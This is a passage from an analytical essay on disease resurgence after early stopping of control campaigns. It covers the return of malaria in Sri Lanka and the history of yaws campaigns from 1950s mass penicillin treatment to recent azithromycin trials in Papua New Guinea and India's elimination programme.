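Continued spraying would very probably have prevented the epidemic of 1967–69. The nearest comparison is the first cut in spraying, in 1954–55, when a quick return to spraying pushed malaria back down. The island had the same main mosquito and used the same insecticide both times, and DDT still killed the mosquitoes in 1967, so spraying should have worked again.

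The comparison is imperfect because in the 1950s the spray teams still existed, the infection had less time to spread, and more adults still had some immunity. The episode is better evidence for resuming spraying quickly than for never stopping. It suggests that Sri Lanka might have avoided the epidemic even after it stopped spraying in 1963, if it had kept its teams and sent them back in force when cases began to rise.

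Spraying alone probably could not have controlled malaria indefinitely. Five years of spraying had not eliminated the last indigenous cases. Resistance might have appeared sooner if the campaign had never paused, because each round of spraying favours resistant mosquitoes.

Spraying was still official policy in Sri Lanka in the 1980s, and the country was using malathion, but it recorded 687,599 malaria cases in 1987. Wijesundere and Ramasamy report that a fire in 1986 destroyed much of the imported supply, that people stole malathion to use on crops, and that many householders objected to the smell. A dry year and the resettlement of people without immunity also contributed. Each year, Sri Lanka would have needed insecticides that still worked, teams that reached nearly every house, and families who let them in to keep malaria down by spraying.

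## Why did yaws return after 50 million people were treated?

A single injection of penicillin cures yaws, so the disease looked easier to end than malaria. But health officials had already seen it return after mass treatment with older drugs, partly for reasons that had little to do with the drugs.

### The campaigns before penicillin

Before penicillin, doctors treated yaws with injections of arsenic or bismuth compounds, and a cure took several doses. In the Gold Coast, now Ghana, patients came in large numbers after a doctor in Accra began giving arsenic injections in 1920. One district medical officer treated 7,982 people in 1927, according to *Prevalence of Yaws in Assin District* (Otchere, 1999). Many patients relapsed, however, and *The colonial response to the development of disease in Ghana* also attributes the slow progress of the 1930s to a lack of medical services in rural areas.

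*Clinical, Serological and Epidemiological Features of Framboesia Tropica (Yaws) and Its Control* (Guthe, 1969) describes similar campaigns on Western Pacific islands from 1923 onwards. Teams examined whole communities and treated people with sores, but not their relatives who looked healthy. Few patients received all their injections. Once the sores vanished, villagers concluded that the disease had gone, and health officials lost interest in following up. Yaws returned within a few years of each of these campaigns.

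Long-acting penicillin, available from 1948, removed the problem of unfinished treatment. Because it stays in the body longer than the two to three weeks yaws usually takes to appear, it can also cure people who are infected but not yet ill. However, officials could still lose interest in controlling the disease.

### Whom the teams treated

WHO and UNICEF supported mass campaigns against yaws in 46 countries between 1952 and 1964. TIME reported in the 1950s that the aim was to eliminate yaws from Africa within ten years, at 12 cents an injection. At first the teams treated only people with visible yaws. This reduced new cases only briefly, so they began treating household contacts too (Rinaldi, 2008, *Yaws: A Second (and Maybe Last?) Chance for Eradication*).

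Antal and Causse (1985), in *The Control of Endemic Treponematoses*, summarise the policy that followed. Teams should examine at least 90% of the population, come back to look for missed and new cases, and treat everyone who might carry the bacterium, including people with latent infections. But the teams could not test the blood of millions of villagers to find the latent infections. They therefore decided whom to treat from the share of people with visible signs of yaws:

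| Share of villagers with active yaws | Who received penicillin |
|---|---|
| Above 10% | Everyone |
| 5–10% | Patients, all children under 15 and close contacts |
| Below 5% | Patients, their households and other close contacts |

The lower two tiers saved penicillin and work but left some latent infections untreated. In a village of 500 people, for example, 15 (3%) might have active yaws and another 30 might have latent infections. That ratio is plausible, since Guthe reports that in some badly affected places 20–30% of people had active yaws, while blood tests showed past or present infection in 60–70%.

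Under the lowest tier, the team treats the 15 patients and, say, 90 contacts. Latent infections tend to cluster around patients, so suppose 15 of the 30 people with latent infections are among those contacts. The other 15 get no penicillin. If a fifth of them relapse over the next five years, the village will have three new infectious patients after the team has left. If the team instead offers penicillin to everyone and reaches 90%, it misses only about three of the 30 latent infections.

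The middle tier covered the children but missed adults with latent infections who were not known contacts of a patient. There could be many of them. In Western Samoa (now Samoa), 82% of adults tested positive at the start of the campaign, although the test also reacted to some other conditions.

Field experience also favoured treating everyone. Whole-village treatment in part of Nigeria reduced yaws within one year to a level that took two to three years to reach in Indonesia, where teams treated selectively and returned regularly. Delegates at an international yaws conference in Enugu, Nigeria, in 1955 generally agreed that teams should treat everyone even where fewer than 10% had active yaws. The tiers nevertheless stayed in use. *Yaws in the Western Pacific Region* (Capuano and Ozaki, 2011) reports that WHO's 1984 recommendations still based treatment on them.

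### When the teams could stop

In 1960 a WHO expert committee set three conditions for ending mass treatment and routine resurveys. The last survey had to have reached at least 80% of the population, no more than 2% could have active yaws, and no more than 0.5% could have infectious yaws.

In a district of 100,000 people, these limits allowed 2,000 people with active yaws, 500 of them infectious. WHO's first malaria threshold would have allowed the same district only 50 new cases a year.

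The figure of 500 holds only if yaws was equally common among people the team had not seen. If the team examined 80,000 people, the limit allowed 400 infectious patients among them. Villagers who missed a survey often lived in remote places, where yaws was more common. If 2% of the other 20,000 were infectious, the district could have 800 infectious people and still pass. It could also have any number of latent infections, because none of the three conditions measured them.

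Some places would have met the conditions, or nearly met them, before treatment began. In Guthe's study area in Tonga, 2.0% of people had active yaws and 0.08% had infectious yaws when the campaign started. In his Malaysian study area, the figures were 0.6% and 0.4%, already within both limits. Meeting the conditions could therefore show that yaws was rare, but not that it had stopped spreading.

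The committee did not count this as eradication, which it defined as three years without an indigenous case and no positive blood tests in children under five. Between the two stages, local clinics were supposed to keep looking for cases, with the help of regular school surveys, and the limits made sense only if they did.

### What happened in Western Samoa

Western Samoa shows how well a thorough campaign could work. Guthe gives the results of each survey:

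| Survey | People examined | Active yaws | Infectious yaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955–56 | 93,767 | 10,356 | 2,767 |
| 1956 | 59,761 | 38 | 13 |
| 1957 | 99,736 | 36 | 28 |
| 1958 | 97,000 | 12 | 12 |
| 1959 | 98,470 | 11 | 11 |
| 1960 | 100,446 | 5 | 5 |
| 1961 (children only) | 28,820 | 8 | 8 |

Active yaws fell from 11% to 0.06% in about a year. The 1956 survey reached only 62% of the population and could have missed many cases. But the 1957 survey reached nearly everyone and found only 36 cases, so the drop was real.

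By 1957 the country had 28 infectious people in a population of 100,000, about one eighteenth of the number allowed under the limits WHO set in 1960. The teams kept going anyway, and every survey up to 1961 found a few more infectious patients.

A sample survey in 1965–66, ten years into one of the best-run campaigns, found no infectious patients among about 10,000 people. However, the more specific of two blood tests was positive in 1.7% of children. Some of the older children might have caught yaws before the campaign, but Guthe concluded that transmission had nearly but not completely stopped among those born since it began.

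The surveys also show why officials might have wanted to stop. The teams found one active case for every nine people they examined in 1955–56, but only one for about every 20,000 in 1960.

### How many people did the campaign treat?

Published figures for how many people the campaign treated vary widely. Rinaldi (2012) writes in *Yaws Eradication* that it treated about 300 million people, while Marks and colleagues report that it examined 300 million and treated 50 million. Rinaldi also quotes the medical historian Nancy Leys Stepan, who blamed the differing figures on poor reporting in many of the countries.

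The often-quoted 300 million is probably a count of examinations at some earlier date, and certainly not of people treated. According to Guthe's table, which runs to 1966, teams examined about 154 million people in their first surveys and carried out 368 million examinations in all, because they saw many people more than once. In Western Samoa, they carried out nearly 590,000 examinations in a population of about 100,000.

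Guthe's table gives 47 million people treated, including contacts and people with latent infections as well as visible cases. In Africa, the number treated equalled 73% of the number first examined. Some of these treatments happened at later surveys, but even in the worst-affected of Guthe's study areas only 26% of people had active yaws. Most of the Africans who received penicillin therefore probably had no visible signs of yaws. Treating them was good practice, but it means the campaign did not cure 50 million visible cases. The 47 million also includes smaller numbers of people treated for the related diseases pinta and non-venereal syphilis.

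The initial number of infections is also uncertain. WHO estimated in 1950 that 160 million people were infected, Guthe puts the figure at more than 100 million, and many later accounts use 50 million. The often-cited 95% reduction is the fall from 50 million to an estimated 2.5 million in 1964. A fall from 160 million to 2.5 million would be a 98% reduction.

Treating visible cases explains only part of the fall of 47.5 million, because the teams treated only about 47 million people in total, many of them contacts. The campaign must also have prevented many new infections. Some patients would have received penicillin elsewhere, and others' sores would have healed without treatment, though some of these people would still have had latent infections. The number of visible cases could therefore fall faster than the number of people carrying the bacterium.

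The campaign also left out many countries. At least 85 have reported yaws at some time since 1950, and WHO helped only 46 of them.

### Handing over the last 5%

In the late 1960s, governments and WHO began handing the work of the specialised yaws teams to ordinary local health services. Asiedu, Amouzou and colleagues (2008) report in *Yaws eradication* that these services were supposed to find the remaining 5% of cases, but in many countries were too weak to do it. WHO's *Endemic treponematoses* (1981) states that small pockets of active disease remained in 1970, when the programmes moved on to surveillance.

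The teams had gone to villages and examined everyone, but the clinic staff who replaced them mostly waited for patients to come. Many never did, because yaws is most common in places far from any clinic, rarely kills, and causes sores that often heal for a while without treatment. Younger nurses and doctors also had little chance to learn what yaws looked like.

Two much later surveys in Ghana suggest how many cases clinics missed. Otchere reports that in 1993 the national yaws programme found that only 30% of cases were being reported. In *Yaws Prevalence, Lessons from the Field and the Way Forward towards Yaws* (2014), Agana-Nsiire, Kaitoo and colleagues describe a 2008 search of schools in three districts that found 4,006 suspected cases. They conclude that routine reporting missed 97% of cases, because the same districts had reported 135 in one month just before the search.

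The 97% figure is probably too high. The search counted all the current cases it found, while the monthly reports counted only patients who had recently come to a clinic. Yaws sores last for months, so several months of reports would be a fairer comparison. These districts had reported 16,319 cases between 2005 and 2007, or about 450 a month, so 135 was unusually low. But even five months at 450 would total little more than half the cases the search found, and the search covered only schoolchildren.

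One school in the 2008 survey also shows how quickly yaws can reappear. Health workers had treated 184 children there in March. In October they found 86 new cases, and five of the treated children had sores again. Agana-Nsiire and colleagues attribute the new cases to contacts and latent infections that the first visit had missed. But they had no laboratory confirmation, and other bacteria can cause similar sores.

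Officials gave up the specialised teams for understandable reasons. Malaria killed far more people than yaws, and childhood vaccination promised to save more lives for the money. Kingsley Asiedu, who ran WHO's work on yaws, told the Bulletin of the World Health Organization in *The return of yaws* (2008), "The disease was not eliminated, but the programme got eliminated." He added that governments stop treating a disease as a priority when only a few cases remain, although those cases are the most expensive to find.

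### The resurgence of the 1970s

Ghana has the clearest record of a resurgence. According to Otchere, 10–15% of people had yaws before the mass campaign of 1956–66, which cut that to below 0.5%. The Medical Field Unit, which had run the campaign, kept searching for cases for five years. The government then disbanded the unit and moved its staff into the general health service. Reported cases rose from 3,343 in 1969 to 12,747 in 1971, 43,766 in 1973 and more than 71,000 in 1976.

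If the five years began when the campaign ended in 1966, the unit lasted until about 1971. Reported cases had nearly quadrupled by then, so losing the unit probably did not start the resurgence, but it left Ghana without a team that could stop it.

CDC, the US public health agency, reports an "almost 10-fold" rise between 1969 and 1979, while Otchere's figures work out to about 14-fold. Reported cases had already fallen from their peak by 1979, and neither series includes patients who never reached a clinic. Better reporting could explain some of the increase, but not all of it, because surveys confirmed that yaws was common again. CDC reports that in 1980, 703 of every 100,000 people in surveyed villages in the worst-affected regions had active yaws.

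That is 0.7%, about a third of the 2% limit at which WHO's 1960 conditions allowed mass treatment to end. A national health service could be dealing with tens of thousands of cases a year while even the worst regions were within that limit.

The return of yaws in the 1970s was patchier than the general resurgence many accounts describe. Côte d'Ivoire also had a lot of yaws that decade, but the available figures don't show a resurgence there. Otchere's table lists between about 10,700 and 17,400 reported cases a year from 1971 to 1979, with no upward trend. In Indonesia, reported cases fell steeply over the same period.

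Yaws had a local resurgence in Papua New Guinea. A campaign had treated more than 90% of the population between 1953 and 1958, and for years afterwards health workers reported fewer than 500 cases a year. Officials stopped requiring doctors to report the disease. National figures rose slightly after 1973. Then cases on Karkar Island increased so fast in 1977 that the authorities treated the whole island the following year. Surveys before the 1978 treatment found yaws in 0% to 27% of the people examined.

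Yaws returned most completely in the Solomon Islands, though later. At least 14.5% of people there had active yaws before the campaign of 1956–58. Capuano and Ozaki found no documented cases between 1970 and 1981. When an outbreak began in the Western Province in 1981, health workers mistook it for tropical ulcers, another skin disease, and laboratory tests did not confirm yaws until 1984. By then, 3,994 of the 29,235 people examined in the province (13.7%) had active yaws, almost as high a rate as the national one before the campaign.

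These local epidemics did not bring the worldwide total back to its earlier level. In 1995 WHO estimated that 460,000 people had infectious yaws, 400,000 of them in West and Central Africa. This figure leaves out active cases that were not infectious, so it can't be compared directly with the 1964 figure of 2.5 million, but it is far below even the lowest estimate for 1950.

### Where the infection survived

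Guthe lists three possible sources of new cases after a campaign. Teams could miss people with sores, latent infections could relapse, and infected travellers could bring yaws in from elsewhere.

Latent infections can explain why yaws reappeared in the first few years, even in places where every visible sore had healed. But the outbreak in the Solomon Islands came 23 years after the mass treatment, too long for the infection to have just stayed dormant. Yaws must have either kept spreading there unnoticed or come from abroad. Papua New Guinea was the nearest likely source, but the Shortland Islands, which are close to it, had no reported cases, so unnoticed local spread seems more likely. Each person who relapsed could infect a few children, some of whom would then develop latent infections and keep the disease going for several more years.

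Yaws also returned where the campaigns had missed people. In Vanuatu, teams treated 94% of the population in 1958, but about two thirds of the people on the island of Tanna went untreated because people there refused for political reasons. When yaws increased again in Vanuatu in the late 1970s, the increase was on Tanna.

Blood tests in Nigeria also support this. In the Midwestern Region, where the first survey had reached fewer people, 82% of the children with positive tests in the 1960s had no history of treatment. In Northern Nigeria, where coverage had been better, the share was 31%. Guthe judged that yaws was more likely to return in the Midwestern Region.

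Some researchers suspected an animal source, because wild monkeys in Africa carry a closely related bacterium. Capuano and Ozaki point out that yaws returned on Pacific islands that have no monkeys and was eliminated in India, which has many. Animals could still play some part in Africa, but yaws can return without them.

Drug failure does not convincingly explain the return of yaws either. In a study of 39 children on Karkar Island, 11 showed signs of relapse or reinfection after penicillin. The researchers suspected that the bacterium had become less sensitive to the drug, but nobody has confirmed this, and it is hard to tell a failed treatment from a new infection.

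Success did make the next outbreak easier in one way because, as in Sri Lanka, a generation of children grew up without the disease and had no immunity to it. They still lived in crowded homes with little water or soap, and children with cuts on their legs played together. Penicillin had changed none of these conditions, and Guthe concluded that drugs alone could not rid poor rural areas of yaws.

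### The 1978 resolution and the second campaign

In a 1978 resolution, the World Health Assembly asked countries to search actively for yaws, interrupt its transmission as soon as possible and report regularly to WHO. It still wanted them to do this through integrated programmes. Integration had failed in the 1960s partly because active searching had stopped, so combining the two was reasonable, but it required local services that many countries still lacked.

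Ghana's first attempt began in 1979 and ended in less than a year because the money ran out. A second campaign, from 1981 to 1983, combined penicillin with vaccination against yellow fever. CDC reports that active yaws in the surveyed villages of the worst-affected regions fell from 703 to 53 cases per 100,000 people by the end of 1981. Otchere reports that prevalence was 62 per 100,000 at the end of the campaign. No comparable effort followed, and in 1995 clinics reported more than 52,000 cases, or over 300 per 100,000 people. Clinics probably missed most cases, so the real increase may have been larger.

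The same thing happened faster in the Solomon Islands. After mass treatment in 1984, follow-up visits to selected villages found no further cases. By 1986, clinics in the treated areas were reporting yaws again. Teams returned in 1987 and treated 24,216 people, of whom 2,070 had visible signs of the disease.

Benin, Burkina Faso, Côte d'Ivoire, Mali, Niger and Togo also renewed their efforts in the early 1980s, but none sustained them. Asiedu told the Bulletin of the World Health Organization that attention shifted to HIV and other priorities after 1985. WHO had lost its yaws specialists by 1990, and many countries stopped reporting cases around then. WHO began a new eradication effort in 2012, using the oral antibiotic azithromycin, but its *Yaws (Endemic treponematoses)* lists 16 countries where the disease was still endemic in 2024.

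### Places where yaws did not return

Several Pacific countries kept most of their gains against yaws. In one set of initial surveys in the region, Fiji had the highest prevalence of active yaws, at nearly 29%, but it recorded only three cases between 1969 and 1984. Tonga reported its last seven cases in 1976. Teams in the Cook Islands examined about 99% of the population in 1960 and found 31 people with yaws, and Capuano and Ozaki know of no recent cases there. Malaysia had six imported cases in a single family in 1988 and one outbreak of ten cases in 1989.

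Yaws also kept declining in the Americas. *Yaws in the Americas, 1950–1975* reports that annual cases fell from more than 44,000 in the early 1950s to 437 in 1975, and that the disease remained a serious problem in only a few communities. Antal and Causse found that it was still declining ten years later. However, Guthe mentions a resurgence in Haiti in the 1960s.

Thorough searching is one likely reason for these successes. Teams in Western Samoa examined nearly the whole population in four consecutive years after cases had become rare, and treated the cases they found. High coverage at the start was not enough in Papua New Guinea, which had also treated more than 90% of its people.

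Living conditions probably explain much of why yaws returned in some places and not others. Yaws becomes rarer as people become less poor. In Ghana's 2008 survey, 0.23% of schoolchildren in the town of Asamankese had suspected yaws, compared with 8.6% in the remote subdistrict of Akroso. Where families have water, soap, shoes and a clinic nearby, the reproduction number R may stay below 1, and the last infections can die out even if nobody finds them all. In a village where R is still above 1, yaws can spread again from a single missed case.

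No study has separated the effects of better living conditions from those of better searching for cases, and countries with one often had the other. Penicillin was also becoming easier to get, and treatment for other illnesses would have cured some yaws infections. A country where yaws stayed away may therefore have had a better campaign than Ghana's, or conditions there may have become less favorable for yaws to spread.

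## What have newer attempts to end yaws shown about stopping early?

The penicillin campaigns had no comparison groups, so it is hard to know what longer or more thorough treatment would have achieved. Two later studies in Papua New Guinea give better evidence. Researchers followed an island for three and a half years after mass treatment in one study, and randomly assigned communities to one or three rounds of mass treatment in the other.

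### The strategy of 2012

In January 2012, researchers in Papua New Guinea reported that a single oral dose of the antibiotic azithromycin worked as well against yaws as a penicillin injection. After six months, azithromycin had cured 96% of the children who took it and penicillin 93%, according to the summary in *Integrated mass drug administration for yaws eradication* (Xu, Yohogu and colleagues, 2026). Tablets are much easier than injections to give to a whole village. WHO's *Eradication of yaws* (2012) calls the result the most significant finding on yaws in 60 years. Also that January, WHO set a target of eradicating the disease by 2020.

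The plan is called the Morges strategy, after the Swiss town where experts met that March. Health workers first offer azithromycin to everyone in an affected community, with or without sores, and try to reach at least 90%. This should also cure the kind of latent infections that selective treatment missed in the 1950s. Teams then return every three to six months, examine the whole community, and treat only people with visible yaws and their contacts. Local clinics treat patients who come in between visits. This follow-up resembles the consolidation phase of the malaria campaigns.

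### The resurgence on Lihir Island

Mitjà, Godornes and colleagues (2018), in *Re-emergence of yaws after single mass azithromycin treatment followed by targeted treatment*, tested the strategy in the 28 villages of Lihir Island. In 2013 their teams treated 13,490 of the 16,092 residents, or 84%. Every six months they searched the schools and then went house to house, treating everyone with a skin ulcer, along with their household members, close family friends, schoolmates and playmates. They counted a case as active yaws only if a swab contained DNA from the yaws bacterium.

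| Months after mass treatment | People examined | Cases of active yaws | Share of those examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before treatment) | 13,490 | 238 (estimate) | 1.8% |
| 6 | 13,166 | 59 (estimate) | 0.4% |
| 12 | 13,204 | 19 | 0.1% |
| 18 | 15,977 | 17 | 0.1% |
| 24 | 11,792 | 13 | 0.1% |
| 30 | 14,935 | 31 | 0.2% |
| 36 | 14,765 | 36 | 0.2% |
| 42 | 13,601 | 51 | 0.4% |

The first two counts are estimates because the teams swabbed only some of the sores. The lowest count, 13 cases, came from the survey that reached the fewest people, 67% of the population. But the rate had been just as low six months earlier, when the teams reached 92%, so the fall was real.

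Yaws came back on Lihir while teams were still visiting every six months and treating every case they found. The only people they had stopped treating were those with no sores and no known contact with a patient. Over the last 18 months of the study, prevalence doubled about every ten months. At that pace it would have returned to 1.8% roughly five and a half years after the mass treatment.

At each survey after the mass treatment, between 36% and 61% of the new cases were in residents who had been absent for it and had not travelled since. Only about 16% of the original population had missed the treatment. Mitjà and colleagues think most of these cases were relapses of latent infections. They had not tested the blood of the people who missed treatment, but about 30% of children in a random sample tested positive before it. If children made up the same share of the missed people as of the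 whole island, the teams missed about 1,070 children, and perhaps 320 of them had latent infections. That would be more than the number of active cases on the island at the start. Some of the missed people may instead have caught yaws later from someone else, and the study's data don't distinguish these infections from relapses.

Besides relapsing, yaws was spreading again, since another 27–53% of the cases at each survey were in residents who had been present for the mass treatment. The share of islanders who had been through that treatment was also shrinking. By the last survey, they made up at most 72% of the 18,836 people in the census.

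Travellers and new arrivals accounted for 40 of the 208 confirmed cases after the mass treatment. Genetic typing supports a mostly local source for the rest. The researchers found three strains before treatment and only one at month 24. After that, the same strain caused all 76 cases they could type in people who had not travelled. The Wellcome Sanger Institute describes a later study that sequenced whole genomes and found several sub-lineages of that strain, so the new cases did not all descend from a single patient whom the teams had missed.

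The share of children aged 1–5 with strongly positive blood tests, which suggest recent infection, looked reassuring throughout the resurgence. It fell from 14% to below 2%, and the teams found no such cases at month 30 or month 42. Mitjà and colleagues took this, together with the loss of genetic diversity, as a strong sign that transmission had largely stopped. But they tested only 68 children in this age group at month 42, and finding none is compatible with a true rate of about 4%. Meanwhile, 6.6% of children aged 6–15 had strongly positive tests, and active cases had risen from 13 to 51 in 18 months.

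### Resistance to azithromycin

The Lihir study also recorded the first known yaws infections resistant to azithromycin. An 11-year-old boy with ordinary yaws took a full dose at the 30-month survey, and his sores had improved two weeks later. At the next survey he had new sores, and the bacteria in them carried a mutation that makes azithromycin ineffective. Four other boys from his village, all his relatives or friends, had infections with the same mutation. Penicillin cured the first boy, and the doctors also gave it to the other four.

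Mitjà and colleagues suspect that the mutation arose in the first boy during treatment and then spread. The eradication programme was probably responsible, because after the mass treatment, doctors on the island used azithromycin only for yaws and some sexually transmitted infections. The mutation doesn't seem to weaken the bacterium, so resistant strains could persist even if people stopped taking the drug. In some developed countries, 64–100% of strains of the related syphilis bacterium have become resistant to this class of antibiotics.

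WHO responded in February 2018 that mass treatment should reach at least 90% of people and that countries should consider another round if it reached fewer. By that rule, a second round should have been considered on Lihir, where treatment reached 84%. Low coverage is only part of the explanation, though, since 90% would still have missed 1,600 people. Mitjà and colleagues recommended two or three rounds, six to twelve months apart. They cite a model in which eradication requires each targeted round to treat more than 65% of latent infections, and they doubt that treating patients' contacts can reach that many.

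Repeated rounds should help a great deal if different people are absent each time. With 84% coverage, one round misses 16% of the population, while three independent rounds miss 0.4%, or about 65 people on an island like Lihir. In practice the same people often miss every round, because they live far away or don't want the drug, so the benefit will be smaller.

### One round or three

John, Beiras and colleagues (2022) tested this in Namatanai District, near Lihir, in *A Trial of Three Rounds of Mass Drug Administration with Azithromycin*. They randomly divided 38 wards, each a group of three to five villages, into two sets of 19. In one set, with 30,438 people, teams gave one round of mass treatment and then treated only cases and contacts at months 6 and 12. In the other, with 26,238 people, teams offered azithromycin to everyone all three times.

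| Months | Active yaws, one round | Active yaws, three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 102 cases (0.46%) | 87 cases (0.43%) |
| 6 | 5 (0.03%) | 3 (0.02%) |
| 12 | 38 (0.15%) | 5 (0.02%) |
| 18 | 47 (0.16%) | 10 (0.04%) |

Even before treatment, yaws in Namatanai was below WHO's 1960 limits for ending mass treatment. Six months after the first round, the two groups looked almost the same, and a health officer could reasonably have concluded that yaws was nearly gone from both. A cyclone had blocked roads and kept the teams from many villages, so they probably missed some cases, but this affected both groups.

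From then on, the groups differed only in whether people with neither symptoms nor known contact with a patient got more azithromycin. A year later, active yaws was about four times as common in the one-round group, where the teams had treated only cases and contacts after the first round. The relative risk is 3.54 in the accepted manuscript and 4.08 in the published article, as quoted by Xu and colleagues. Blood tests also found latent yaws in 6.5% of children in the one-round group and 3.3% in the three-round group. Because the wards were assigned at random, this is the best evidence available that continuing to treat everyone after yaws has become rare keeps its prevalence lower.

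Three rounds of treatment did not eliminate yaws. Cases in the three-round group rose from three to ten between months 6 and 18. John and colleagues suggest that infections may have come in from neighbouring one-round wards, or that the teams missed latent or active cases. Covid travel restrictions prevented them from checking whether the number stayed low after month 18.

*Haemophilus ducreyi*, another bacterium that causes skin ulcers and responds to azithromycin, gives some reason for doubt. At month 12, its ulcers were a third as common in the three-round group as in the other group. By month 18, six months after the last mass treatment, they were equally common in both, at 0.13%. For this bacterium, the extra rounds seem to have provided control that faded once they ended.

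### What the extra rounds cost

The three-round group received 59,852 doses, and the larger one-round group received 24,848. John and colleagues calculate that preventing one case of active yaws took about 500 extra doses, and preventing one latent infection in a child took about 100. The extra doses may not have added much expense, because generic azithromycin is cheap compared with the cost of reaching remote villages, and the teams visited every ward in both groups every six months anyway. The calculation covers only 18 months. If yaws kept growing in the one-round wards after that, the extra doses prevented more cases than calculated, but if yaws later rose to the same level in the three-round wards, the doses mainly delayed cases.

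Resistance may be the more serious drawback. Three infections in the trial had a resistance mutation, which differed from the one on Lihir and so probably arose separately. All three appeared at the last survey in the three-round group, which had only ten active cases by then. None of the 47 cases in the other group was resistant. The numbers are very small, and one patient could have infected the other two. But repeated treatment with a single drug favours resistant bacteria, just as repeated spraying favours resistant mosquitoes. Yaws programmes can at least still use penicillin.

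Coverage in an ordinary campaign can be much lower than in these studies. In late 2023 Papua New Guinea began a single round of mass treatment in West New Britain, a province of 320,000 people, combining azithromycin with three drugs against parasites. Xu and colleagues report that only 54.8% of the population received azithromycin. Clinic visits for yaws still fell by 41% compared with New Ireland, the province that includes Lihir and Namatanai, and stayed down for at least six months. On Lihir, however, the resurgence did not appear until after the second year, so six months of fewer visits are weak evidence of what will follow.

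### How India kept yaws from returning

India's first campaign against yaws, from 1952 to 1964, cut the share of people with the disease from 14.4% to 1.1% in Odisha and from 5.6% to 0.3% in Andhra Pradesh. Health workers then stopped searching for cases and waited for patients to come to clinics. Narain, Jain and colleagues call it ironic that the work went to general health services in areas that had virtually none (*Eradicating successfully yaws from India*, 2015). Yaws was spreading again by the late 1970s.

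India tried again in 1996, starting in one district of Odisha, and by 1999 the new programme covered all 51 districts where yaws was known. Health workers went from house to house twice a year, before and after the monsoon, carrying a picture card of the disease. They gave penicillin to patients and their contacts. Reported cases fell from 3,571 in 1996 to 735 in 1997, 281 in 2002 and 46 in 2003, according to WHO's *Eradication of yaws in India* (2015). Health workers found the last patient in November 2003, in Odisha's Mayurbhanj district.

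The government waited until September 2006 to declare yaws eliminated, and searches continued once a year after that. From 2007 every formerly affected district had to report rumours of yaws each month, and doctors investigated them. The government promised 5,000 rupees to any confirmed patient and 500 to the first person to report one, but nobody claimed the money. Between 2009 and 2011, health workers tested the blood of 18,217 children aged 1–5 in villages that had once had yaws and 39,319 in villages that had not. None tested positive. Sixteen teams of experts inspected the programme in 2014, and WHO certified India free of yaws in May 2016, according to a United Nations news report, *Yaws and maternal and neonatal tetanus eliminated from India*. By then India had gone twelve and a half years without finding a case.

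India succeeded with targeted treatment alone, the approach that failed to hold yaws down on Lihir, probably in part because India had much less yaws to begin with. The 3,571 cases in 1996 were among about 2.7 million people at risk, or about 0.13%, compared with 1.8% on Lihir. Yaws had been several times more common when India's first campaign ended than when the second began. The second programme also searched for seven years before it found the last case, twice as long as the whole Lihir study.

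Searching may not fully explain India's success, since there were no comparable districts without the programme to measure it against. WHO reports that India's health services improved greatly in the decade before 2015. These improvements came too late to explain the fall in cases up to 2003, but they may have helped to keep yaws from returning. India had also used house-to-house searches and penicillin for patients and contacts in the 1950s. One of the clearest differences the second time was that health workers kept searching until there were no cases, and for years afterwards.

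The direct cost from 1996 to 2013 was about 90 million rupees ($1.43 million), or about $200 per reported case. The programme relied on existing health workers, so this figure probably leaves out most of their regular pay.

### Where yaws stands now

WHO missed its 2020 target and now aims to eradicate yaws by 2030. The disease was endemic in 16 countries in 2024, and WHO lists another 82 countries and territories that once had it and whose current status is unknown. India is the only country that WHO has certified as free of yaws, although Marks and colleagues write that Ecuador has also reported eliminating it.

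Ten countries reported 152,164 suspected cases of yaws in 2024. *Guidance for conducting and evaluating serological surveys* (Mitjà, Gass and colleagues, 2025) gives the 2023 total as 222,652, from 13 countries. The two totals can't be compared directly because Indonesia, which reported 88,646 cases in 2023, had not yet sent its figures for 2024, and neither had Malaysia or the Central African Republic. Without Indonesia, the 2023 total was about 134,000, so reported cases in the other countries rose by at least 14%. It is unclear how many of the suspected cases were yaws. Laboratories confirmed only 996 cases in 2024, because most patients never have a test.

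The 2025 guidance, from a working group that WHO set up, is much more cautious about stopping than the 1960 rules. In badly affected areas, it calls for three rounds of mass treatment, each reaching more than 90% of people. After the last reported case, a country should wait at least two years and then test the blood of children aged 1–5 in at least three surveys, a year or more apart. Fewer than 1% should test positive each time. That limit is still above zero, but any confirmed infection should lead to more testing and a new search for cases.

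To certify a country free of yaws, WHO requires three years without a case or any sign of new transmission, starting two years after the last reported case. A country that still had yaws in 2026 therefore can't qualify before 2031. Eradication requires WHO to certify every country, so the 2030 target almost certainly can't be formally met, even if transmission stops everywhere by then.

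## Why can a handful of survivors rebuild a whole epidemic?

Malaria came back in Sri Lanka after a low of 17 recorded cases, and yaws came back on Lihir after a low of 13. Luck partly determines whether a disease regrows from so few cases, and how fast it does so depends mainly on its reproduction number once the campaign eases.

### What a campaign changes and what it leaves alone

Spraying lowers the reproduction number from R0 to RC, but only while the insecticide lasts. Suppose R0 is 3 and spraying prevents 80% of transmission. RC is then 0.6, so the disease dwindles. If the country stops spraying after ten years, the reproduction number rises back towards 3.

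Cohen and colleagues, following Nájera, distinguish this return to the old equilibrium from "rebound", a hypothetical overshoot of the old level in a population that has lost its immunity.

Unlike spraying, a round of mass treatment with penicillin or azithromycin removes infections but hardly changes how easily the remaining ones spread once the drug has left people's bodies. A yaws campaign therefore has to remove nearly every infection, or repeat the treatment before the rest have multiplied.

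### How fast malaria regrew in Sri Lanka

Cohen and colleagues give 150 cases for 1964 and 538,000 for 1969. Doubling 150 twelve times gives about 614,000, so the rise took slightly fewer than 12 doublings. Over five years, that is an average of one every five months, or roughly a fivefold increase each year. Steady growth at that rate would have looked like this:

| Year | Cases at a steady rate | Share of the 1969 total |
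|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 150 | 0.03% |
| 1965 | 770 | 0.1% |
| 1966 | 4,000 | 0.7% |
| 1967 | 20,000 | 4% |
| 1968 | 105,000 | 19% |
| 1969 | 538,000 | 100% |

Cases take about two and a half years, half of the whole period, to reach 10,000, which is less than 2% of the final number. A chart of yearly totals would look almost flat until then, even though each year of delay makes the eventual job five times bigger.

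Actual growth was less regular than in the table. The count for July to September 1967 is equivalent to about 3,200 cases a year, far below the table's 20,000. Cases doubled about every eight months until then and about every three months afterwards. These figures are rough because they rely on multiplying one quarter's cases by four, and malaria in Sri Lanka is seasonal. Abeyasinghe and colleagues report a main peak from December to March and a smaller one from June to October.

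Changes in detection matter too. If health workers missed nine out of ten infections in 1964, the true starting number was 1,500 infections. Growing from 1,500 to 538,000 takes eight and a half doublings, or one every seven months.

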